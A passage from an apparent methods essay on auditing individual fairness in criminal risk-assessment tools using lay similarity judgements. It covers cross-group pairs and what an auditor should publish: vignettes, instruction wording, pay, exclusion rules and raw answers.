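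An audit can fix this by including pairs from different groups in the sample and reporting them separately. Even a few such pairs help a lot, because each one judged similar can also limit how far apart the scores of other people in the two groups can be. If A and B are in one group and their scores must be within 0.05 of each other, and B's score must be within 0.05 of C's in the other group, then A's and C's scores can't be more than 0.10 apart.

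For these pairs, the auditor should also report who got the higher score. Suppose that 100 of the pairs with one black and one white defendant exceed the tolerance, and the black defendant has the higher score in 80 of them. If the tool's inconsistencies were random, the auditor would expect about 50, give or take 10. The overall rate of 22% would be the same in both cases, so the auditor can't use it to tell a noisy tool from one that consistently favours one group.

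If people are unwilling or unable to compare defendants across groups, the auditor can still use the group error rates, which would at least show the effect of adding 0.2 to everyone's score in one group.

### What the auditor should publish

The federal review sets a good standard for reporting counts. Its appendix gives the number of people at each risk level who did and didn't reoffend, by race and sex, so readers can recalculate the error rates themselves. Among white men scored on the general scale, 1,172 of the 6,175 who didn't reoffend had a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 19%. Among black men, it was 2,994 of 7,373, or 41%.

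An audit based on lay judgements should be as easy to check as any other, but the auditor has more to disclose because more of the audit depends on their choices. Readers need the vignette exactly as participants saw it, including headings, since a heading can reveal a fact that the profile leaves out. They also need the full wording of the instructions and the question, because asking whether two people are "similar enough that very different scores would be unfair" could easily produce different pairs from asking whether they are "similarly likely to reoffend". Finally, they need to know what participants were paid, including the formula for any bonus, so that they can work out whether some answers paid better than others.

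The auditor should state the rule for excluding participants, say whether it was fixed in advance, and report how many people it excluded. Publishing the violation rate with and without those people takes one extra line and shows whether the rule changes the result. The auditor should also report at least the panel's age, sex, race, education and where participants were recruited, both before and after exclusions.

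The raw answers are the most valuable thing to publish, because other people can use them to redo the audit with a different tolerance or a stricter majority. Each row needs a participant code, the two defendants, the answer, the response time and whether the pair was a repeat. The defendants can be listed by their record numbers in the tool's file, which also helps with the Broward data because ProPublica's terms restrict redistribution.

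Shah publishes the question wording, the instructions and the pay, which is more than many studies do, but not the individual answers. The training results have a smaller gap that is just as easy to fix. Each violation rate is the plain average of the rates for black and white defendants, but the paper doesn't give the separate rates or the number of pairs behind them. A violation rate of 22% could mean 22% in both groups, or 10% in one and 34% in the other.
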